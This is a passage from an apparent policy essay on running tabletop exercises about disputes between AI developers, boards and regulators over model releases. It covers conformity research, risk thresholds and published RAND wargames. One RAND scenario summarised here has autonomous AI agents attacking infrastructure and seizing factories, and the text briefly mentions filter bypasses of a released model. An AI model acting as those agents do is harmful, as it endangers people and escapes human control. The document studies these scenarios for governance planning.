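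The debrief is the discussion after play ends. HSEEP planners hold one with the players immediately, called a hotwash, and another among the staff. Both contribute to the after-action report, which records what the exercise showed and what should change. Parson considers a critical debrief essential because a vivid experience makes people too confident in its lessons, even though they have seen only one run of one story. Participants should ask which events happened because of how the organisers wrote the scenario, and whether the same events would happen at work.

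Debriefs often suffer because earlier parts have overrun. Organisers can protect the time by deciding beforehand which inject to drop.

### The invented case: a three-hour exercise

Eight people take part. A chief executive, a head of safety and a product manager form the management, and three directors form the board. The regulator consists of one official from a testing centre and one from a security agency. A facilitator, three note-takers and a control team of two staff the exercise. Each party has its own room, and there is a larger room for joint discussion.

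The session opens with 15 minutes on the rules. Turn 1 and Turn 2 last 40 minutes each, with a 10-minute break after them. Turn 3 takes 30 minutes, which leaves 45 minutes for the debrief.

| Inject | Who receives it | Disagreement it should expose |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1: test scores of 6 and 9 out of 20 | The board sees only the 6, the regulator only the 9, management both | Who knew what and when; then facts and thresholds |
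| Turn 2: a reported bypass of the safeguards | Management | Facts |
| Turn 2: the rival launches early | Everybody | Thresholds |
| Turn 3: a government order with immediate effect | The chief executive | Authority |
| Turn 3: the confidential reason for the order | The official from the security agency | Who knew what and when |

#### Turn 1: different test results

It is Monday, and the rival will launch in two weeks. All three parties have the framework's phrase "about half", the board's rule that it must approve "a release", and the letter that gives the regulator ten working days to comment. The board's paper was written last week, before the outside test was finished, so it contains only the developer's score. The outside tester has sent its result to management and the regulator.

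Everybody reads for five minutes, then spends another five writing a sealed judgement. Each person chooses whether to release to everyone, release to vetted users or delay, gives a reason, and names the lowest score in the outside test at which they would delay. For the next ten minutes, the parties may message one another. Management can tell the board about the 9, but its briefing doesn't mention this.

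The parties then meet, and the facilitator reads out both scores. They take five minutes to write a second judgement and 15 minutes to discuss it. If a director who wanted a general release now prefers release to vetted users, the parties had disagreed because they had different information, and prompt reporting would have prevented it. If management and the regulator still differ, the facilitator asks each whether a capable attacker would do as well as the outside tester. Different answers suggest that they disagree about the facts. If both say yes, but management would wait only at a score of 11 and the regulator at 7, they disagree about thresholds.

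#### Turn 2: a bypass and a rival

It is now Thursday of the second week, the ninth of the regulator's ten working days. The facilitator announces that the model went to 20 vetted firms on Monday, six of them abroad, regardless of what the parties decided before. This may annoy participants who voted for a delay, but it means the staff don't have to prepare a different story for each possible decision. The facilitator does not say who approved the limited release and gives each person five minutes to write down who must have. The answers show whether the board thinks its rule covers vetted users.

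Management then receives a message from an engineer at one of the firms. She has bypassed the filters and got the model to complete two of the hard attack tasks. She has not tried the others and does not know whether a weaker model could do the same. The parties are still in separate rooms and have 15 minutes, during which management has to decide whether to tell the others. Those who know about the bypass write down what they think it gives an attacker, what they would do, and what test would change their mind. If management thinks the bypass is a minor flaw and the regulator thinks it gives access to the model's full abilities, they disagree about the facts, and experts could settle the dispute by running the remaining tasks.

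The staff collect these answers before announcing that the rival has launched four days early. If both injects came at once, nobody could tell which one had changed a decision. Everyone then takes ten minutes to decide again, and the group spends the last ten minutes of the turn together.

The rival's launch does not change the test scores, so the facilitator asks anyone who now wants a wider release to explain why. A manager may answer that delay now hurts the company more, which means she will accept more risk when competition is stronger. The regulator may reject that reasoning, in which case the two disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The manager may also say that attackers can now get the same help from the rival's model. The parties can ask for a test of both models to check that factual claim.

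#### Turn 3: an order

On Friday afternoon the control team hands the chief executive an order from the trade ministry, which no participant represents. The order gives the developer 30 minutes, counted in real time, to cut off all foreign users, and national security is the only reason given. Management cannot tell which employees of the domestic firms are foreign nationals, so it can comply fully only by switching the model off for everybody. In the scenario the chair of the board is on a flight, so the chair waits outside the room for the first ten minutes.

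The official from the testing centre learns of the order only if somebody tells him. The official from the security agency reads in a note that the ministry suspects one of the foreign firms of passing access to another country's armed forces. She may share this only with permission, which the control team takes 15 minutes to grant.

After 25 minutes, the facilitator asks whether the model is on or off and who gave the instruction. Each person writes down whether the chief executive could act without the board, whether the ministry had the power to issue the order, and what would get the order lifted. The first two answers show where the parties disagree about authority, and the third shows whether they have understood one another. If management writes that repairing the filter would be enough, it has been working on the wrong problem, because no repair would remove the ministry's suspicion.

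If someone objects that a trade ministry could never do this, the facilitator asks which law would prevent it and writes down the answer for a lawyer to check. Before June 2026, many people in Anthropic's position might have said the same about export controls.

#### The debrief

Participants first spend five minutes writing down what surprised them, so that the most senior person does not influence their answers. The note-takers then take ten minutes to read out who knew what at each point. Many participants will learn only then that another room had the answer to their question. For the next 15 minutes, the group discusses which of these events could happen in a real release and which came from the script. For example, the organisers invented the chair's flight, but the lack of a deputy with her powers may be a real problem.

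For the last 15 minutes, the participants split into two groups, each with at least one manager, one director and one official. Parson proposed a similar change of roles after his exercise, so that people would stop defending their side. Each group drafts one change to the rules that all its members could accept, names the person who will carry it out and sets a date. One group might have the official from the testing centre find out, by the end of the month, whether silence after ten working days counts as consent.

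## Recording and measuring disagreement

In the three-hour exercise, the participants repeatedly stop talking and write down answers on their own. This takes longer than letting them talk while a note-taker records what they agree on, but such notes would probably miss much of their disagreement, because people adjust their answers to the ones they have already heard and rarely mention facts that nobody else in the room knows.

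### Pressure to agree

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch had people say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The task was easy, but everybody else in the room was working for Asch, and in most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. His subjects made errors in over a third of those rounds. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33 per cent, which fell to 25 per cent when they paid people for correct answers. On political questions, 38 per cent of answers followed the group.

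A release decision is more like the political questions, since nobody can check the answer by looking. High stakes would not necessarily make people more independent. Franzen and Mader cite an earlier, small study in which money reduced conformity on easy tasks and increased it on hard ones.

People may follow a group because they want its approval or because they take its answers as evidence. Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, tried to separate these motives with 101 students in New York. Each student judged 36 sets of lines, and accomplices posing as other participants gave a wrong answer on 24 of them. Students who sat with the accomplices and answered after hearing them made an average of 7.08 errors in the accomplices' direction. The average fell to 1.67 among students who first wrote their answer on a sheet of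 paper, even though they neither signed it nor handed it in. Students who signed their sheets and handed them in averaged 2.52.

Writing an answer down helped more, however, when the answer stayed on the page. In another version of the experiment, partitions separated the students, who saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel. They made 5.92 errors on average without writing anything, 3.90 if they wrote on a pad and wiped it clean after each round, and 1.37 if they used ordinary paper. Deutsch and Gerard also promised some students theatre tickets if their group was among the most accurate. These students made 12.47 errors, about twice as many as students without a group prize, and nearly half of them mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. A management team with a shared launch target may feel a similar obligation, even when an objection would help it meet the target.

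### Facts that only one person knows

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three jurors who all know the same two facts pointing to guilt. Each juror also knows a different fact pointing to innocence. Each one would convict, having seen two facts for guilt and one for innocence, so counting their separate verdicts produces a conviction. Together, though, they know three facts for innocence and two for guilt, so laying out all the evidence could produce an acquittal.

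Groups often fail to share all the evidence their members hold. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose between three invented candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. When every student read everything, 83 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each student read about all of his bad points but only two of his good ones, with a different two for each student. The members of each group still had all the information between them, but only 18 per cent of these groups chose him. Where the material made one weaker candidate look best to everybody, discussion raised that candidate's support from 61 per cent of the students to 75 per cent.

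Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance, since a fact four people have read is more likely to come up than a fact only one has read. People also tend to argue for what they already prefer. A later meta-analysis of 65 such experiments, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was divided among members. Winquist and Larson (1998) report in *Information pooling* that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much of the unshared information its members discussed.

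In the invented case, a member of the testing staff might know that several of the developer's 14 failed attempts ended because the software crashed. That would make the score of 6 out of 20 a poor guide to what the model can do. If the head of safety and the chief executive speak first and both call the score reassuring, the tester may never mention the crashes.

### Sealed judgements before and after discussion

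A sealed judgement protects against pressure to agree because the participant writes it before hearing anyone else, but it does much less to bring out hidden facts. Stasser and Titus's students had also recorded their preferences privately before the discussion, and the researchers had warned them that other members might have different information. The sheet should therefore ask for the facts behind the decision, especially any that the participant thinks the others don't know.

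The facilitator should then read out the facts before anybody hears the decisions. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, found that groups whose members learned one another's preferences at the start were worse at uncovering hidden information because they paid less attention to the facts. Mojzisch told the British Psychological Society that 90 per cent of group discussions start with members exchanging preferences. A chair who opens by asking each person for a view on the launch may cause the same problem.

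After the discussion, everybody writes a second judgement before the facilitator reveals who decided what. A participant who has changed her mind also names the fact or argument that changed it. She has probably learned something if she names the software crashes, but she may have given in to the majority if she can name nothing new. This check is imperfect because people who gave in can find a respectable reason for changing their minds. It is most useful when several people change in the same direction and none of them can say why.

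Writing a judgement down can also make people hold on to it for too long. Deutsch and Gerard's students stuck to what they had written, which helped because they had been right. A manager who has written "release" may stick to it because she wrote it down, even when the evidence no longer supports it. The facilitator can make a change of mind easier by asking on the first sheet what evidence would reverse the decision, so that someone who later reverses it is following her own rule.

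In 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed the voting procedure of the expert committees that advise it on new drugs and medical devices. Members used to vote aloud in turn, giving their reasons as they went. Since then they have voted simultaneously and explained their votes afterwards. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares the transcripts of 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016. About 45 per cent of votes were unanimous before the change, and 26 per cent were afterwards.

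Most of the fall in unanimity came from members discussing more varied topics before the votes, though it may also have mattered that late voters could no longer copy early ones. Members also put more of their questions to one another and spoke for more equal lengths of time. Perhaps members who cannot watch the others vote have to find out beforehand what the others know. The advice seems to have improved too, since a smaller share of the recommended drugs later left the market or received the FDA's strongest type of warning, although other changes at the agency over those years may have contributed. Unlike the experiments with students, this evidence comes from real decisions about dangerous products.

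Much of the advice in the FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) also suits a release exercise. The question should have few qualifiers and no double negatives, and the chair should clear up its meaning before the vote, never during it. Otherwise two people may give different answers because they understood the question differently. The FDA generally rejects secret ballots and recommends that somebody read out each member's name and vote soon after the voting, because it wants to know which expert holds which opinion. Exercise staff likewise need to know which party wrote each sheet, and to match a person's two judgements. They can use code numbers if participants fear that a candid answer will reach a court or a newspaper.

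### Separating facts from thresholds

A decision on its own does not reveal whether a party is worried about the evidence or unwilling to accept the risk. A simple model of the choice separates the two. Let p be the party's probability that the release will lead to serious harm, H the size of that harm, and B the benefit of the release. The expected harm is p × H. A party that weighs expected harm against benefit releases the model if

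p × H < B.

Dividing both sides by H gives p < B/H. The ratio B/H is the party's risk threshold, t, the probability of serious harm at which the release stops being worthwhile. If a party values the benefit at 30 units and the harm at 1,000, its t is 3 per cent. (A capability threshold, by contrast, applies to what the model can do.)

Suppose the sealed judgements in the invented case contain these numbers:

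| Party | Probability of serious harm (p) | Risk threshold (t) | Decision on a general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 1% | 3% | Release |
| Board | 1% | 0.5% | Delay |
| Regulator | 5% | 3% | Block |

The board and the regulator both oppose the release, but anybody reading the minutes would miss that they disagree about the probability and the acceptable risk. Suppose the outside tester spends another week on the model and finds that attackers could do little with its nine successes. The regulator lowers its p from 5 to 1 per cent, which is below its threshold, and drops its objection. The board still objects, because its p was already 1 per cent and its threshold is 0.5 per cent.

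The facilitator can diagnose a dispute by giving one party the other's p and seeing whether that party's decision changes. With management's p of 1 per cent, the regulator would release the model, so the regulator and management disagree over facts and should commission more tests. Management and the board have the same p. More tests might lower it below 0.5 per cent, but they would still disagree about every future model with a risk between their thresholds, so they need to discuss how much risk the company should take.

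Values of t can also differ partly because participants disagree about facts. The board's 0.5 per cent could result from a benefit of 5 units and a harm of 1,000, or from a benefit of 30 and a harm of 6,000. In the first case, the directors may be ignoring revenue that management counts. In the second, they may expect an attack to spread from one hospital to many, a possibility that security experts could help assess. Participants should therefore record on the sheet which harm and benefits they had in mind.

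The formula also shows how a compromise can hide a dispute. Suppose that a release to vetted users would bring half the benefit and do a fifth of the harm if something went wrong. Each party's t then rises by a factor of 2.5, to 1.25 per cent for the board and 7.5 per cent for the other two. All three can accept the limited release without anyone changing p. That may be a good outcome for this model, but the parties could leave believing that they agree, and the dispute would return as soon as management proposed a general release.

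The numbers mean little unless everyone is estimating the same thing. Instead of "serious harm", the sheet could specify "within a year of the release, criminals use this model to shut down a hospital, and could not have done so with other tools". The last clause matters because much of the argument over Claude Fable 5 was about what weaker models could already do. Few people have a firm sense of the difference between 0.5 and 1 per cent, so the sheet should also allow a range. If the regulator answers "2 to 8 per cent", the range includes its threshold of 3 per cent, so its opposition is less firm than it would appear from a single figure.

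These questions add to what participants learn from naming the lowest test score at which they would delay the release. If a director would delay at 9 and a manager at 11, they may have different risk thresholds, or the director may think a score of 9 makes an attack more likely than the manager does.

### What the formula leaves out

Some decisions will not match the numbers participants write down. An official may write p = 1 per cent and t = 3 per cent but still block the release because the developer has not submitted a legally required document. The facilitator should look for such mismatches and ask about them, because they can reveal a legal duty that nobody had mentioned or a figure that the participant made up to fill in the form.

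The sheet also needs a separate question on who has the authority to make the decision. A director may consider the release too risky but believe that the decision belongs to management. Another may consider it safe but vote against it because management ignored the board's rules.

The formula also omits timing. It compares releasing now with never releasing, but the usual alternative is to release somewhat later, after more tests. On management's figures, the benefit is 30, the harm is 1,000 and p is 1 per cent, so releasing now is worth 30 − 10 = 20 units. Suppose a month's delay would reduce the benefit to 28 but allow time for a conclusive test. There is a 10 per cent chance that the test finds a 10 per cent risk of serious harm, in which case management cancels the release. Otherwise it finds no risk, and management releases the model. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 28 = 25.2 units, more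 than releasing at once, although p is well below t. Real tests are never this conclusive, which makes waiting less valuable. But a party that wants to wait may agree with one that wants to launch on both p and t, and disagree only about what another month of testing would show.

Some participants will refuse to give probabilities. They may think any figure for an unprecedented event is guesswork, or that no benefit can make up for certain harms. A lawyer may advise against writing "5 per cent chance of serious harm" in any document a court could obtain. The staff should record the refusal and its reason, because pressing for a number would produce one that nobody believes. They can still ask what the person would do if a given event happened, and what evidence would change that.

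### Comparing six short scenarios

A single scenario cannot reveal a pattern. In about an hour, the three parties can read six short scenarios and give sealed judgements on each, without acting any of them out. Suppose that each party gives one answer per scenario, either to release the model or to delay it:

| Scenario | Conflicting test results | Management | Board | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
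| 1. The developer's test gives 6 out of 20, the outside test 9 | Yes | Release | Delay | Delay |
| 2. Both tests give 2 out of 20, and a rival launches tomorrow | No | Release | Release | Release |
| 3. One outside tester gets past the filters, and another cannot | Yes | Release | Release | Delay |
| 4. Every tester gets past the filters on the day before launch | No | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| 5. The model exceeds users' instructions in one test but not in another | Yes | Release | Delay | Release |
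| 6. Both tests give 5 out of 20, and the regulator has not finished its review | No | Release | Release | Delay |

Three parties form three pairs (management and board, management and regulator, board and regulator), so six scenarios give 18 pairs of judgements. With only two possible answers, a split always leaves one party against the other two, so two of the three pairs disagree. Four of the scenarios split the parties, so 8 of the 18 pairs disagree. If "release to vetted users" were a third option, the parties could give three different answers, and all three pairs would then disagree.

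Three of the four scenarios that split the parties contain conflicting test results, and neither of the two unanimous scenarios does. The organisers should therefore look first at how the parties deal with conflicting tests. Perhaps management trusts its own staff, the regulator relies on the worst result, and the safety framework does not specify which result counts. No party in the table is always the cautious one. In scenario 5 the board disagrees with all the other parties, possibly because the regulator thinks its mandate covers only cyber-attacks.

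The 44 per cent disagreement rate describes only these six scenarios, which the organisers deliberately chose to be ambiguous. The 18 pairs are also not independent, because when two parties differ on a scenario, the third must differ from at least one of them. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real releases, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of releases that split the parties would run from about 30 to 90 per cent. The link between disagreement and conflicting tests could also be due to chance. If four of the six scenarios split the parties for unrelated reasons, the three with conflicting tests would all be among those four one time in five.

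The organisers can check the pattern better by giving the parties scenario 1 again with one detail changed, so that both tests give a score of 9. If all three now choose to delay, the conflict between the tests probably caused the original split. If management still wants to release, it has some other reason, such as a higher risk threshold. Another group of managers, directors and officials should also answer both versions, since the first group may remember what it wrote.

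### If-then plans and a public registry

Participants can give sealed judgements without promising anything about a real release. An if-then plan, by contrast, states in writing and in advance what a party will do if a specified event occurs. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that a public authority collect such plans in a Scenario Response Registry. Mengesha is concerned that safety frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and mostly describe what happens inside one company. If prevention fails, developers and governments will have their most important conversations for the first time, or without knowing how the others reason.

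An independent panel with rotating membership would write the scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a dated plan in a standard format, stating what event would make them act, what they would do, and what money and staff they had set aside for it. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps, suggest improvements, and update the scenarios after drills and real incidents. A small version would need only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans, and regular tabletop exercises.

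People who can't agree on a probability can still file a plan, because they only have to say what they would do. Comparing plans can also reveal a conflict before it happens. Suppose management in the invented case files "If the regulator has not commented by the end of the tenth working day, we launch on the eleventh", and the regulator files "If new test results arrive during our review, we restart the ten days". Both plans are reasonable, but if the outside tester's result reaches the regulator on the eighth day, management will launch in the middle of the review.

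Mengesha supports the registry, which is still only a proposal, with climate experiments in which players could pay jointly to prevent a catastrophe. Their cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much money was needed. A registry could reduce uncertainty about what other parties will do, but not this kind of uncertainty, since nobody can file the true level at which a model becomes dangerous. The comparisons with nuclear safety and public health are more helpful, because those fields have fixed duties to notify others and shared scales for classifying incidents.

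#### Cheap talk and vague plans

A company can file a good plan and ignore it when a launch is at stake. Economists call promises that can be broken without penalty "cheap talk". Mengesha expects dated, comparable filings to discourage it, and would add rewards and penalties. Companies with good plans could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A company could also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

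A bond works only if an outsider can tell whether the event has occurred, so a trigger such as "9 or more out of 20 in the outside test" works better than "serious concerns". The bond would also have to be worth more than a few weeks' lead over a rival, and it is unclear what would hold a government agency to its own plan. Exercises are an easier way to check whether a plan is reliable. If management's plan promises to tell the board about any outside result within a day, but management withholds the score of 9 during the exercise, the plan is unreliable even if management was sincere when it wrote it.

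Companies have good reasons to keep their plans vague. As Mengesha acknowledges, ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and a precise trigger limits managers' discretion. Regulators may also prefer vagueness, since a developer that knows the exact trigger can aim just below it. Rewarding high-quality plans could just produce longer ones. One way to test a plan for vagueness is to give it and a new scenario to two outsiders and ask each what the party would do. If their answers differ, the plan is too vague to rely on. A precise plan can still be useless if its trigger is so extreme that no model will reach it.

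Plans that refer to competitors need to be read together. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has allowed for lowering its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. If several developers filed plans like this, one developer lowering its safeguards could lead the others to do the same, and a reviewer who read only one plan would not see this risk.

#### Confidentiality

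Attackers could learn from a detailed plan which safeguards a company expects to fail, or a foreign government could learn what officials are watching for. Mengesha suggests that the scenarios could be public while only the parties concerned and the authority see the plans. Such restrictions protect secrets but prevent outsiders from judging whether the plans are good.

Restricted access would not have solved the problem in the Fable 5 dispute, where some officials reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had used an earlier model. No agency would record a current suspicion in a registry that developers can read, but an agency could file a plan for handling one, such as "If we act on intelligence that we cannot share, we will tell the company that repairing the safeguard is not enough". Such a plan would have revealed nothing about China, and it could have spared Anthropic from arguing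 about the wrong problem.

Developers would also worry about their regulators. California can already enforce a company's published framework, so lawyers there would want to know whether a filed plan creates a new duty. Mengesha thinks transparency may improve coordination considerably even without legal commitment. If so, the authority should tell companies in advance how it may use their plans, or they will file only what they are already obliged to do.

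#### Competition law

Mengesha does not discuss competition law, although the proposal would have rival companies explain when they would delay or restrict a product. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements that restrict competition. Rivals can get into legal trouble just by exchanging plans they would normally keep from one another. Two developers that both file "We will wait if the other waits" may be acting responsibly, but a competition lawyer could see the plans as an agreement to hold back products. Neither a safety motive nor a government's invitation to file would automatically protect them.

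The authority can lower the risk by collecting each plan separately, leaving out prices and launch dates, and telling a company only where its plan conflicts with a public body's. But developers would then learn little about one another, which would remove part of the benefit Mengesha hopes for. Explicit legal permission to exchange safety plans would solve the problem more completely, though legislators would have to define it narrowly enough to stop companies from using it to agree on launch dates.

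The exchange between a developer's management, its board and a regulator largely avoids this difficulty because they do not compete with one another. Mengesha prefers starting with local or sector-specific pilots to waiting for a global agreement. One developer and one regulator could begin by exchanging one-page statements of what each will do if test results conflict or the ten working days run out.

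## What exercises on advanced AI have done and found

Most published exercises on advanced AI begin after a model has done harm and test how a government would respond. A dispute over a release happens before any harm, when the parties can still disagree about whether the model will cause any. The published results are therefore only indirect evidence about the oversight of releases, though some reveal problems that a regulator would also face before a launch, such as depending on the developer for most of what it knows about a model.

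### RAND's Day After exercises

The largest series comes from RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. It focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical technology commonly defined as an AI that can perform every intellectual task at least as well as a human, though experts' definitions vary. According to Girven, who works on the series, RAND had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios by autumn 2025, which took participants more than 1,400 hours in total. On the web page of its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND now refers to "hundreds" of simulations.

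RAND adapted the format from its older "Day After" exercises. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the US president on security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the group on an invented crisis, and the participants ask questions, discuss several courses of action and recommend one to the president. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they repeat these steps. The facilitator then asks them what they now think of their first response. In some sessions they also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to find what could have prevented it.

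Participants don't have to prepare, so RAND can easily repeat a scenario with many groups. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything it does not mention stays as it is today. Participants represent the interests of their office but need not imitate anyone who has held it. Note-takers record the discussion. RAND's analysts then look for the issues that decisions depended on, the capabilities participants wished the government had, and the plans they wished had been ready.

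Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that the series focuses on crises because they think the US government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly through rules made in advance. They expect policy to develop in response to particular incidents. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 fits that expectation fairly well, since a reported jailbreak set it off. The limited release of GPT-5.6 does not, because officials asked for it before the launch, without an incident to prompt them. An exercise that opens with a crisis skips the stage at which officials made that request.

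#### Robot Insurgency: who is to blame

Fifty people took part in four sessions of this scenario in spring 2025. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group was an official, compared with only one of the 12 people in the third.

In the first turn, participants learn that a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, investigators establish that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories. They do not communicate with anyone, and their goals are unknown.

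In the first turn, participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war that called for a forceful response, partly to deter China from moving in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it.

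The disagreement was mostly over facts, since better evidence about the attacker would have resolved much of it. Participants in every session wanted the government to invest in tracing such attacks faster. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised.

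In the invented case, releasing the model to a few vetted firms could be such a step, since management and the regulator might both accept it no matter which test score is the better guide.

Every group also wanted to shut down only the systems most at risk. Participants realised they didn't know which systems were in use, whether a selective shutdown was possible, or how to arrange one with the companies that make and run the systems. Anthropic had a similar difficulty in June 2026, when it could not cut off its foreign users without cutting off others too. In two sessions, participants discussed putting shutdown switches into many products and raised concerns about security and civil rights.

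Participants also expected to depend on private companies for information. Most AI experts work outside government, so some participants suggested a standing arrangement under which AI developers would help officials analyse a dangerous model quickly. This would work less well if one of those developers had made the model, because the company would be assessing its own product while the government decided what to do about it.

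RAND made small changes to the scenario over the four sessions. The results come from notes on open discussion. Smith and colleagues report, for example, that participants discussed the public's reaction in two of the sessions, which does not show how many people held each view. Because participants did not give sealed judgements, the notes also leave out anybody who disagreed with the group's recommendation but kept quiet.

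#### Two Moonshots: whether to believe a company

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions in which the government has to assess a developer's claims. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion trying to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers to be AGI, and asks for direct government support.

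Participants had to decide whether to believe the company's claims, and wanted the government to be able to check them itself. A regulator needs the same ability before a release. A company that wants public money has a reason to exaggerate what its model can do, but one that wants to launch the model without restrictions has a reason to make its dangerous capabilities look weaker. An agency could compare what the same company tells investors or the treasury with what it tells the people reviewing a release.

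Participants also disagreed about which danger mattered most. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Others, who worried more about safety, were prepared to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. If participants had separately recorded how likely and how bad they thought each danger was, the organisers could have learned whether more intelligence about China's programme would bring the two sides closer.

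The participants' sense of urgency depended partly on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. A manager who believes the first company to launch will keep most of the customers may likewise want to cut a review short. The facilitator of a release exercise could ask such a manager how long she thinks the advantage would last, and her answer would be a factual claim that others could dispute.

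#### Viral Uplift: whether to restrict models

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions that involved 119 participants, more than the other two scenarios for which RAND gives figures. In the scenario, an AI model helps somebody create a new virus, which escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants' highest priority was better disease surveillance, so that the government would notice an outbreak sooner.

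Their other recommendations depended partly on whether they thought it more effective to restrict AI models or to pursue the people who might misuse them. They also had to judge whether AI changes the biological threat fundamentally or mainly strengthens groups that were already dangerous. The second judgement affects the first, because restricting a model achieves little if only skilled groups can use its help and they could manage without it. Restrictions achieve much more if the model allows people without training to succeed. Anthropic and the US government had a similar disagreement over Fable 5, about whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything that weaker models did not.

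This scenario comes closer to a release decision than Robot Insurgency does, because restricting a model is one of the options. But the participants are responding to a pandemic that AI has already helped to cause, so they may favour restrictions more than they would before a launch, when the benefits of release are obvious and the pandemic is only a possibility. The organisers could test this by giving half the groups the developer's test results without the pandemic and asking them what restrictions they would impose.

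### Three European cabinets and a model that the state had funded

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used the same method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the cabinet.

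The scenario concerned FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor's model appeared with the same capabilities and few safeguards. It was open-weight, so anybody could download it and run it on their own computers.

The cabinets could not reliably assess FlowGPT themselves, so they depended on risk assessments that the developer provided voluntarily and that might be biased. This finding is the most clearly relevant to releases. A regulator in that position can disagree with a developer about how much risk to accept, but it can hardly dispute the facts without evidence of its own. In the invented case, the regulator has the outside tester's score of 9 out of 20. If it had seen only the developer's score of 6, it might have approved the launch, and nobody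 would have noticed a disagreement.

Participants wanted independent testers and regular information from developers, and suggested using public funding and procurement contracts as leverage. A government has the most leverage before it signs a contract. Once it has paid the developer and praised it in public, acting against the model means admitting its own mistake. Ministers in the exercise had to weigh that embarrassment, and the economic cost of harming a national champion, against the damage from the attacks. An exercise on a release could include this conflict by having one participant play the ministry that funded the developer.

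The participants also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding. They concluded that governments should agree on thresholds in advance. A threshold as loose as the "about half" in the invented case would not save much time. Governments would need a number, a source for it and a person who decides whether the attacks have reached it.

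In the first turn, the government still had some control over FlowGPT, and one proposal was to restrict access to the model, which is a kind of release decision made after launch. The open-weight model removed that option because a developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. The parties would therefore have had to settle any disagreement about that model before its release, a stage the scenario did not include.

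Every participant played a national minister. Nobody represented the European Commission, which can now demand a developer's documents and test its model. These powers could reduce the dependence on what a developer volunteers, though they would not have solved every problem, since participants found international negotiations too slow for the crisis. A fourth session could test this by including a Commission official and seeing whether the ministers know what to ask for.

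### Games in which companies have a team

In RAND's published scenarios, participants can discuss companies but not act for them. Intelligence Rising, a game that grew out of a 2017 role-play at Oxford and Cambridge, usually has two teams playing governments and two playing technology companies. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total.

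In each turn, every team chooses its actions without knowing what the others will do. It may take two policy actions of any kind, a limit that reflects how little attention leaders have to spare. A company that lobbies for a treaty and improves its security, for example, can take no other policy action that turn. Each team also divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", which sets out the discoveries needed to develop each application. The facilitator then works out the results of all the choices together, taking account of each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

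Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Races between the teams made the situation less stable, cyber security mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could abruptly change the direction of a game. Companies' interests were also hard to reconcile with those of governments, and the same difficulty would arise in a dispute over a model release.

These findings come from a structured interview with the game's three senior facilitators. They have seen far more games than any player, but they may remember the dramatic ones best, and they know what the game is supposed to teach. The game is meant partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks, and its rules create something like a race from the start, so it is not surprising that players found races dangerous. The agreements players reached are more interesting, because players could choose any policy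 action and the rules did not force them to negotiate.

In Intelligence Rising, one team plays each company. Players may argue about whether to use a new technology, but the facilitator receives only their final decision. The game therefore can't show what happens when a chief executive wants to launch a model and the directors do not. A simple variation would split one company into two teams, management and the board, and require both to agree before the company deploys anything.

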